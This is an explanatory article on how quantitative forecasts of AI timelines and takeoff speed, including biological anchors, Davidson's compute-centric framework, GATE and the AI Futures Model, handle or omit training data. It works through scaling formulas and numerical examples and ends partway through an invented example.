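# Training data in quantitative models of AI takeoff and timelines

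## What takeoff and timeline models calculate, and where data could enter

A timeline model estimates when AI systems will be able to do most of the cognitive work that people now do. A takeoff model estimates how quickly AI will go from doing a modest share of that work to doing all of it, and how fast it will improve after that. Most of these models are based on computing power and research effort. Training data, the text and other material an AI system learns from, is just as necessary, but the equations often have no separate term for it.

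The approach is older than modern AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the number of operations per second performed by computers and by the human brain, and predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces the approach from Moravec to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report, which estimated the computing needed to train a system comparable to a brain rather than to run one. Later models kept this estimate and added a model of the economy.

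### From computing power to a date

An AI system of the current kind is a large neural network. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions of them. Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the network tries to predict the tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make its errors smaller. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication, and a common rule of thumb gives the total:

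training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six arises because each parameter is used in about two operations when the network processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust that parameter. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Raw FLOP are a poor measure of progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer of them. Effective compute corrects for this. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software since some reference year. If software has become ten times as efficient since that year, the run in the example counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. The correction is large in practice. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,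 put the fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is a halving about every nine months. (The phrase has a second use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to the research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running AI systems. The models of timelines mean training.)

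In the basic calculation, the forecaster sets a requirement, which is the amount of effective compute that would suffice to train a system with some capability. The forecaster then projects effective compute forward to find the year when it reaches the requirement.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude more, though he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Effective compute for the largest training run is the product of software quality, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add. Davidson estimated that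 human investment alone would increase effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, falling to 0.4 once a developer could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that it devotes to one run. At an average of 0.5 a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude closes in eight years.

The eight-year figure assumes that nobody uses the new systems for research. Davidson's estimate rose to twelve years when he modelled investment more carefully, then fell to five when he also assumed that AI would take over part of the work of improving software and chips. The median over many runs with varied assumptions was three years. The estimate therefore depends about as much on how much AI helps with its own development as on the size of the gap.

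None of this mentions data, but the formula includes tokens. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that a developer with a fixed compute budget does best to scale parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, draws out one consequence in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025): a method that makes a model Z times smaller cuts its training compute by a factor of Z², because each token takes less compute to process and the smaller model needs fewer tokens. By the same reasoning, a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

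If a developer starts from the example run and closes Davidson's gap half with better software and half with more computation, physical training compute rises a hundredfold. The new run then needs 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. If software did not improve and more computation closed the whole gap, the run would need 200 trillion tokens. A model that tracks only effective compute gives the same date for both paths, provided the total grows at the same rate, even though the second path needs ten times as much text.

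### When AI does the research

To let AI contribute to its own improvement, a model needs some account of how research effort turns into better software. Nearly all of them borrow it from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed an equation for the growth of technology in general. Applied to AI software it reads:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the factor that converts physical compute into effective compute. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ sets how productive that labour is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of people working at the same time less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is positive, every advance in A lowers the growth rate, and only more labour can offset the decline.

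For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, which happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. With human researchers, r mainly determines how fast the workforce must expand to keep progress steady.

Full automation changes the role of r. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, and L becomes proportional to A. Substituting L = kA gives:

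growth rate of A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ − β is positive, because each improvement then raises the growth rate, and slows if it is negative. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling lasts 1.5 months and each later one lasts three-quarters as long as the one before. Research gets harder in both cases. With λ set to 1, the slowdown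 corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the acceleration to an r of about 1.7.

Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and treats the infinity as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take over first. Ord also uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β on A in the equation for A's absolute rate of change. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. From here on, r always means the ratio.

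The step from efficiency to labour is open to doubt. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it holds naturally if A measures the cost of running an AI system. If A measures the cost of training one, a higher A yields more capable systems rather than more of them. The step then requires assuming that their value as researchers rises in proportion, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects to using a single scale at all, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip to improve fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other.

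The equation has no symbol for data. Chan and colleagues state in their derivation that, for simplicity, they ignore possible compute and data bottlenecks. Omitting data matters most in the line L = kA, at least where A measures training efficiency, because a better training method gives a developer better automated researchers only if the developer also has the data to train them on.

### Four ways to treat data

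A modeller can leave data out, tie it to another input, let it be the limiting input, or assume that compute can produce it. In the earlier example of a run that would use 20 trillion tokens, suppose the developer can find only 5 trillion useful ones (an invented figure).

Leaving data out of a model amounts to assuming that the missing 15 trillion tokens will be available, free, when the run needs them. Davidson lists this among the limitations of his framework, which has software and compute as inputs but neither data nor the task environments in which AI systems practise. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, also omits data, on the grounds that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for software. That is reasonable as a claim about the past, but for most of that time developers were enlarging their datasets along with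 their computing power, so the record cannot show what compute achieves when data stops keeping up.

The second treatment ties the growth of data to the growth of something else. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress in data is implicitly proportional to progress in algorithms, so faster research brings more or better data, and data cannot run short on its own. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, notes that data could in practice hold progress back more or less than this, and guesses that modelling data explicitly would lengthen timelines a bit. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues tie data to the economy. AI raises output, a larger economy generates more data, and more data makes AI more capable, so data can strengthen the feedback loop.

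If data is the binding constraint, the developer in the example has only 5 trillion tokens and gains less and less from adding chips. Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits the result. The simpler bottleneck model in Cunningham and colleagues makes data an input to AI capabilities, alongside software efficiency and training compute. The strength of their central loop is the product of two responses: how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities, and how much a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up research. A binding shortage of data pushes the first response, and therefore the product, towards zero, however good AI has become at research. This can delay a forecast date and stall an explosion.

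Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and co-authors that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets a developer get more out of each token, as if the stock of text had grown.

The last treatment counts the data shortage as extra demand for compute. It assumes that AI systems write the missing 15 trillion tokens, or attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Forethought does this in a footnote to its model of an explosion, which counts synthetic data as a way of getting more capability from a fixed supply of compute. Forecast dates hardly change if making good data takes little compute, but if it takes a lot, it competes with training and experiments for the same chips. Forethought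 acknowledges in the same paper that its extrapolation may be too aggressive here, since developers may have to use significant compute to make high-quality data, which past scaling did not require.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

A shortage of fifteen trillion tokens is the easiest kind of data shortage to put into an equation, but it is only one kind. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, uses a finer division that he credits to Herbie Bradley.

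Increasing data quantity means adding more of what a developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles or coding exercises of the same difficulty. Data quality is how well the material demonstrates a skill that the dataset already teaches. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem raises quality, and so does filtering out the worst pages of a web crawl. Data coverage concerns knowledge and skills that are missing from the dataset. For example, a dataset may include thousands of finished financial models in Excel but nothing that shows an analyst building one, or it may have nothing about operating the machines in a factory.

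Of the three, only quantity has its own term in the models, the token count in the training formula. Quality enters through A when a modeller counts better data as better software, as Forethought does. Coverage doesn't enter through either term. Adding a hundred times as many encyclopaedia articles would raise the token count but teach a system very little about running a lathe. Yet a model such as *GATE* maps effective compute directly to the share of the economy's tasks that AI can perform, which assumes that a large enough training run will include whatever each task requires.

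That assumption is safer for some tasks than for others. Chan and colleagues observe that in mathematics and coding, a system can generate its own attempts and quickly find out which ones worked. They add that AI research is largely similar, because an AI agent can make a change, run a test and see the result. In biology, they note, the feedback may have to come from the physical world, where it is slower, noisier or more expensive.

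## Data requirements in the biological-anchors model

Unlike most later models, the biological-anchors forecast has a term for data. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly a system that would make the economy grow ten times as fast. That depends on how many examples the system has to learn from and how long each one is, so she estimated both. She used these estimates only to work out the compute needed to process the data, and the calculation doesn't account for whether that much data could be obtained.

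### The formula

The requirement is a product of three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", meaning a second of experience at human speed. H is the length of one sample in subjective seconds. KP^α is the number of samples the model needs, where P is its number of parameters and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data has grown with model size in existing systems.

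Cotra calls H the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This feedback is immediate when a model is trained to predict the next word, but may take months when it is learning to run a business. If H is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much compute. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and named H as her biggest source of uncertainty.

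Cotra based F on an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the human brain, which she multiplied by ten, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She estimated from existing networks that a model would have about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second, which gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Her worked examples calculate the number of samples with a K of 1,700 and an α of 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises that number by about 74%.

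Take her medium-horizon case, where the median sample lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds:

- samples: 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about two per parameter
- training compute: 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's simulation gives a median about a seventh as large, 3 × 10³⁴, because it draws from full probability distributions instead of multiplying their midpoints. The samples in the worked case add up to about 650 billion years of experience. By comparison, Cotra estimates that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading.

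The medium horizon was one of six anchors, which she weighted by how likely she found each one:

| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Data behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | No sample count; based on one human upbringing |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | Samples of about 32 seconds |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | Far fewer samples, about 5 years each |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | Samples of about 9 hours |
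| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | Samples of about a year |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | No sample count; based on all animal brains in history |

The other 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough. Four of the anchors, with 75% of the weight, use the sample formula. (The genome anchor applies it to a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.)

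In all four, data requirements can make AI more expensive to train, but the supply of data can't run out. If the horizon turns out to be a year instead of nine hours, the forecast date moves later because developers have to wait until they can afford more compute. A lack of suitable year-long tasks to train on would not delay it further.

### Where the samples would come from

Cotra's estimate of the chance that evolution's compute would be enough is conditional on "access to the requisite data and environments". In 2021 she told Daniel Filan, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a shortage of either could make transformative AI come later than her model implied. She thought such factors outside the model mattered less than the uncertainty inside it, where the compute requirement alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological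 anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, but conceded that it essentially doesn't model the difficulty of getting data and environments.

In one of her smaller examples, Cotra estimated that a model able to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about $200 million, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". (The total fits the 3 billion parameters she gives in the text. The printed equation has 10¹¹ instead, which would make the total about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.) With hour-long samples, meeting that condition would take some 65 billion sessions of play, spread over a great many different games because the skill is learning a new one.

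For the longest horizons, Cotra sketched two sources of data. In one, copies of the model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. In the other, the model spends a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, and a person then judges the result. Cotra noted in a footnote that the model would have to run much faster than real time and that human interaction could supply only a tiny proportion of its data. If people graded all 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, each of the world's eight billion inhabitants would need to grade about 80,000, so the grading would have to be automated.

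Cotra also lists ways to avoid long samples. A model might imitate experts, learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or apply what it learned on short tasks to long ones. How much compute this saves depends on the mix of data. In one illustration, she assigns a fraction q of the training data to behaviour that plays out over a second, the same fraction of the remainder to behaviour ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2, and training with the longer horizon takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

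The evolution anchor counts the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate the environment they lived in. Cotra multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at any one time. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* (Sempere, 2022) quotes a passage of her report that explains why no anchor has a term for running the environment. She expected the model to account for most of the computation. Text and code take almost no computation to provide, and video games take about as much as the agents that play them.

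Sempere objected that neurons fire in response to stimuli, so a simulation of evolution has to compute the stimuli too. A commenter replied that giving every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface the equivalent of a high-end graphics card would take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, which would hardly change the total. Giving each of 10²¹ worms a modest card, however, would add seven orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists other estimates, as high as 10⁶⁰ FLOP for a molecular simulation of the whole planet. The forecast dates hardly depend on these estimates, since the evolution anchor has a 10% weight and lies far beyond any affordable training run. The estimates matter more to people who treat evolution as an upper bound on the compute AI could require.

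### What Chinchilla changed

When Cotra wrote, the leading guide to dividing a compute budget was a 2020 study by OpenAI. It recommended putting most of any increase into larger models, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73 and tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. In 2022 this was overturned by the Chinchilla rule, under which parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion. The DeepMind team derived the rule from more than 400 training runs, summarised in Papernotes' *Chinchilla*, and put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat a 280-billion-parameter model that had used the same compute.

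The two rules' data requirements differ little at the scale of 2020 models but greatly at the scale of the anchors. Scaling up GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, to Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP would take about 32 trillion tokens under the OpenAI rule and about 6 quadrillion under the Chinchilla rule, nearly 200 times as many.

Cotra's own formula changes less, because its exponent of 0.8 already made data grow faster than the OpenAI rule did. If one token counts as one sample, her median model needs about two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's rule raises that to 20, increasing training compute about ninefold. The exponent is a guess at this scale, and a commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* interprets that post as allowing values from 0.3 to 1.6. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, adding 0.1 to the exponent α multiplies the sample count by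 28 if K stays the same.

The change was more serious for anyone who had to find the tokens. In *Chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that if developers went back to building ever larger models, it would be a sign that they had run into a data barrier, and they would lose much of the improvement that more data could have brought. Nostalgebraist found the literature too vague to show whether general text was running out, but called the supply in specialised fields such as code "woefully tiny" compared with the gains that more of it would bring. The post assumes that models never see the same text twice.

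### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 starts from a fitted equation rather than from the brain. The Chinchilla team fitted this equation to their training runs, and it predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens. The reducible loss, which is the part of the error that more parameters or training tokens could remove, measures how far the model's text differs from human text. The smaller the difference, the more text a judge has to read to tell them apart. An ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about 460 tokens when the reducible loss is 0.01 (in natural-log units per token), and about 4,600 when it is 0.001.

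The argument is that a model whose output passes for human over the length of a scientific paper could do the work of writing one. The length of the task therefore determines the loss the model must reach, and the equation gives the compute needed to reach it. Epoch AI then lowers this compute estimate somewhat, because real judges are less perceptive than ideal ones.

Here tokens are an explicit input, but the calculation still doesn't compare them with the available supply. It assumes that developers split compute optimally between parameters and tokens, which they can do only if enough tokens exist. If the supply stopped growing, some reducible loss would remain however large the model became, and the judge would always be able to distinguish the model's text from human text beyond a certain length. Coverage is also a problem, because few of the many published papers record the months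 of failed attempts that led to their results.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates how large a training run each of several bottlenecks would allow. It estimates that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens of data will be available by 2030, counting images and video. The 6 quadrillion tokens for Cotra's short-horizon median fall in the upper part of that range on a log scale. Her medium and long horizons require kinds of experience that a count of web pages can't measure.

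### How the forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she had moved it to 2040 by 2022, and most of the dates under discussion in early 2026 fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the model's error mainly to its estimate of software progress. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. The 30% figure came mainly from a study of image classifiers, and she had warned that she spent less time on it than on any other main component. With corrected growth rates, Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

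Overlooking a shortage of data would have made the forecast too early, but it was too late, so any shortage so far has been mild enough for other errors to outweigh it. Better data may explain part of why the forecast was late, since it usually counts as a software gain.

### Was it reasonable to assume enough data?

In 2020 there was a good case for treating compute, rather than data, as the main constraint. Compute was plainly scarce, while GPT-3 had been trained on less than one full pass through its dataset, as a commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* pointed out. The commenter added that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, more compute provides more data because running the system for longer produces more experience. Money can also buy data, and a company that could afford the training run could afford to hire people to prepare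 for it. Finally, if most of the learning came from predicting text, only a little long-horizon data would be necessary.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute and another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. They would work about 20 million hours in total. The medium-horizon case requires nearly 6 × 10¹⁵ hours of experience, about 300 million times as much. At that scale, people can design tasks and check a few results, but they can't supply the samples. Developers are trying to buy what data they can. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on external data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute.

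Compute can generate experience quickly in simulation, where a simulated worker can gain a year of experience in a few hours, but it can't speed up physical-world feedback, such as the results of a clinical trial, in the same way. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra discusses his argument that systems such as self-driving cars have to encounter failures in real conditions before they can learn from them. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

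The argument from text prediction has held up best. Astral Codex Ten cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that by early 2026 AI systems could do tasks that take people hours, and concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds. This conflates two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's H is the amount of experience in each training sample. If a model that learned mostly from short samples can finish a task of several hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, though not conclusive, since developers now also train models on longer exercises. Experiments on a toy task with an adjustable horizon also favor the short-horizon anchor. The number of samples needed had a fixed part as well as a part that grew with the horizon, so long horizons required less data than simple proportionality would suggest, at least when rewards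 aren't rare.

This suggests that the assumption has survived mainly because AI systems needed less long-horizon data than Cotra feared. Nobody has shown that such data could be obtained in the quantities her longer horizons require. The width of her estimate doesn't settle the matter either. Effective compute has recently grown about elevenfold a year, so the extra factor of nine from Chinchilla would add less than a year of delay. But a missing environment causes a delay that lasts until somebody builds it, whatever the price of compute.

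## Later models that leave data out

Cotra calculated her compute requirement from the number of training samples needed. Later modellers kept a compute requirement and added a model of the economy or of a research programme, but left out the number of samples. Most of them acknowledge the omission, and some say how they think it affects their results.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published Davidson's report in 2023. The report centres on a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The user supplies the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks (Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 software), the gap between that level and the compute needed for AI that can do only some of them, the growth of human spending, and the progress that each doubling of research effort produces. At every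 time step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of tasks AI can do. That share determines how much AI adds to research and to the economy, and so how fast software, hardware and spending grow in the next step. The simulation produces paths for software, hardware, spending and GDP, which are used to calculate the length of takeoff.

Tasks in Davidson's model differ only in how much effective compute AI needs to do them, so a single curve shows what share of tasks AI can do at each level of training compute. Davidson explains in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the summary, that the model draws the whole curve from the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap between that and the requirement for a fifth of tasks. With his best guesses, a training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP produces AI that can do every task, a run of 10³²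 produces AI that can do a fifth of them, and a run of 10³⁰ produces AI that can do about 1%.

An unnamed reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, compared this to Moravec's picture of water rising over a landscape, where the height of a task is its difficulty for AI relative to people. The availability of data would change the heights. The reviewer pointed out that developers can generate unlimited training data for coding, because a computer can sometimes check whether code is correct. That would put coding on lower ground than its intellectual difficulty suggests. Kannegieter, another critic, said that a shortage of good data holds back progress in robotics and specialised knowledge, which would put them on higher ground. To include data, Davidson would have to give each task a data requirement as well as a compute requirement, and add an equation for how the data grows.

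Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list "Ignores data/environment" first among four limitations. In the limitations section of his report, he thought takeoff could be slower if data takes a long time to increase, or faster if it can be increased quickly. He suggested that a fuller framework might include a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross either with more compute or with more and better data and environments. Rising investment and AI automation would help with data as they do with compute, but high-quality data, unlike the inputs he modelled, was not already doubling every one to three years.

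When he turned the simulation's output into his own beliefs, he generally made takeoff about 30% longer to account for delays in deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks, and for unmodelled work such as gathering data. This adds about eleven months to a three-year takeoff, and he did not say how much of that was for data. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because progress might jump. Together, the two changes left his median at about three years and raised his 80th percentile from 7.6 years to 10.

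It is hard to tell whether a data shortage would lengthen or shorten takeoff, because takeoff is the interval between two dates and a shortage can delay either one. Suppose that compute alone would bring 20% automation in 2030 and full automation in 2035. If a data shortage delays only the hardest tasks, until 2040, takeoff lasts ten years instead of five. If the shortage instead delays 20% automation until 2035, chips and software keep improving in the meantime. If somebody then solves the shortage, the remaining tasks might take only a year or two, so takeoff would be much faster even though full automation would arrive after 2035.

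### GATE

*GATE* places a similar model of AI inside a standard model of economic growth. Users set the returns to research, how well AI labour combines with human labour, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, and the effective compute needed for full automation. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and hardware and software research to maximize the value of consumption over time. One module converts the investment into effective compute. Another converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available for each of those tasks. A third calculates economic output, some of which the planner reinvests in AI. The model produces paths for growth, investment and automation.

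Epoch AI states that the first module of its model leaves out the availability and quality of data. The model does include limits on energy and an allowance for the heat that vast amounts of computation would release into the environment. To include data, the model would have to treat it as another thing the planner can buy, with its own costs and limits on how fast production can expand.

Leaving data out of a model affects its projected spending as well as capabilities, since a planner who can't buy data has more to spend on chips. In an optional version of *GATE*, investors start out unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as results come in. If real investors reasoned this way during a data shortage, they would conclude from automation's late arrival that it needs more compute than they had thought. They might then buy more chips when they should have bought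 data.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The takeoff forecast that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 was simpler. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the forecasters listed milestones between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortened that time to account for the speed-up from AI, which grew along the way. They assumed a fixed supply of compute.

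This procedure does not represent data separately. Time spent waiting for data can enter only as part of the estimate of how long humans would take without AI, and the AI speed-up then shortens it along with everything else. Suppose a step would take human researchers four years, including one year of collecting records that extra labour cannot speed up. With a tenfold speed-up, the method gives about five months. If the speed-up applied only to the other three years, the step would take about sixteen months.

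The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast in December 2025. Its inputs include projections of the leading AI company's compute and human workforce. They also include estimates of how quickly AI will improve at coding and at "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The model gives dates for an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff, then AI with the research taste of the best human researcher, and finally superintelligence.

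When presenting the model, the forecasters name data, compute and labour as inputs whose growth may slow. The model itself only ties data to algorithmic progress, and this assumption was one reason Lifland lengthened his timelines.

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms currently halve the compute needed for a given result once a year, and better data halves it once every two years. The assumption of proportionality means that this two-to-one ratio holds however fast research becomes. For this, improvements in data must get harder to find at the same rate as improvements in algorithms, and must respond as strongly to more researchers and more experiments. Automation must also speed up both by the same factor, so if automated researchers make algorithmic progress ten times as fast, useful new data must also arrive ten times as fast.

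This is plausible where data is a product of software research, such as a better filter for web pages or a new set of problems that a program can check. It's much less plausible where the data comes from hired experts working at human speed, or from watching how a business performs over several months. In the example, full proportionality would give 15 halvings per year after automation. If progress in data stayed at its old pace and added to progress in algorithms, there would be 10.5, or 30% fewer. The shortfall would be far larger if the new algorithms were little use without new data, because progress would then slow towards the pace at which data arrives.

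### What a benchmark trend carries forward

Davidson and Epoch AI base their compute requirements partly on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project bases its requirement on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters choose a horizon that an Automated Coder would need, extrapolate the past relationship between horizon and effective compute, and find the effective compute at which the curve reaches that horizon.

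Developers were improving training data and increasing compute together, so the curve reflects both. Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute has accompanied four doublings of the time horizon, and that one of the four was due to new training tasks. The benchmark results don't separate that doubling from the other three. If an Automated Coder needs twelve more doublings, extrapolation gives a requirement of a thousand times today's effective compute. But if developers stop finding new tasks, each tenfold increase brings only three doublings, and the requirement is ten thousand times today's. Statisticians call this kind of error omitted-variable bias. The trend can still predict well for years, as long as the omitted input keeps growing as it used to.

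The recent part of the trend may depend especially heavily on new kinds of data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, notes that time horizons have grown faster since 2024. He writes in the AI Futures Project's December post that this is probably because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and he expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute. Reinforcement learning also requires environments to practise in, so developers were adding a type of training material that they had previously used much less. Kokotajlo finds it quite plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate almost all AI research, but he has in mind systems trained on environments that are orders of magnitude more diverse, many of them with far longer tasks. The model has no separate term for the supply of those environments.

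In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates AI revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

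The task-length, uplift and revenue methods gave quite similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement eases concern about the choice of measure, which matters because it is unclear what task length would amount to full automation of coding. But it provides little evidence about the role of data, because all three measures rose while the same companies were enlarging and improving the same training sets. If that stopped, the dates from all three extrapolations would probably be too early.

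Davidson's estimate of the gap has the same weakness. He based it partly on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much compute to train. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude of compute. But GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than GPT-2, and under the Chinchilla rule, two more 300-fold increases in compute would require about 300 times as many tokens. The estimated gap is therefore one of both compute and data.

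Davidson did correct for another omitted input, the compute available for experiments, which had grown exponentially throughout the period from which he estimated r, the returns to software research. Without that growth, software might have improved more slowly. He therefore thought the estimate should be lower, tentatively 2 instead of 3, and reduced his probability of a software-only explosion from about 85% to 70%. A similar correction for data would have been less relevant to his main evidence, which came from image classifiers all trained on the same fixed dataset, ImageNet. It matters more for estimates based on language models, because their training sets have changed with every generation.

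### Data as a sector in an innovation network

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector, such as software, makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. The inputs are the strength of these links, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much of the work in each sector AI has automated. The main result is that explosive growth requires the technological and economic feedback loops together to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. According to the paper, bottlenecks don't overturn this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

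Training data doesn't appear in their abstract, but a network could easily include it as a sector whose output the software sector needs. An example, again with invented numbers, shows the possible effect. Suppose each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency 1.5 times, so that r is 1.5 and software alone would produce an explosion. Now suppose AI's research capacity also depends on data, so that a doubling of software efficiency adds 0.6 of a doubling to capacity and a doubling of data adds 0.4.

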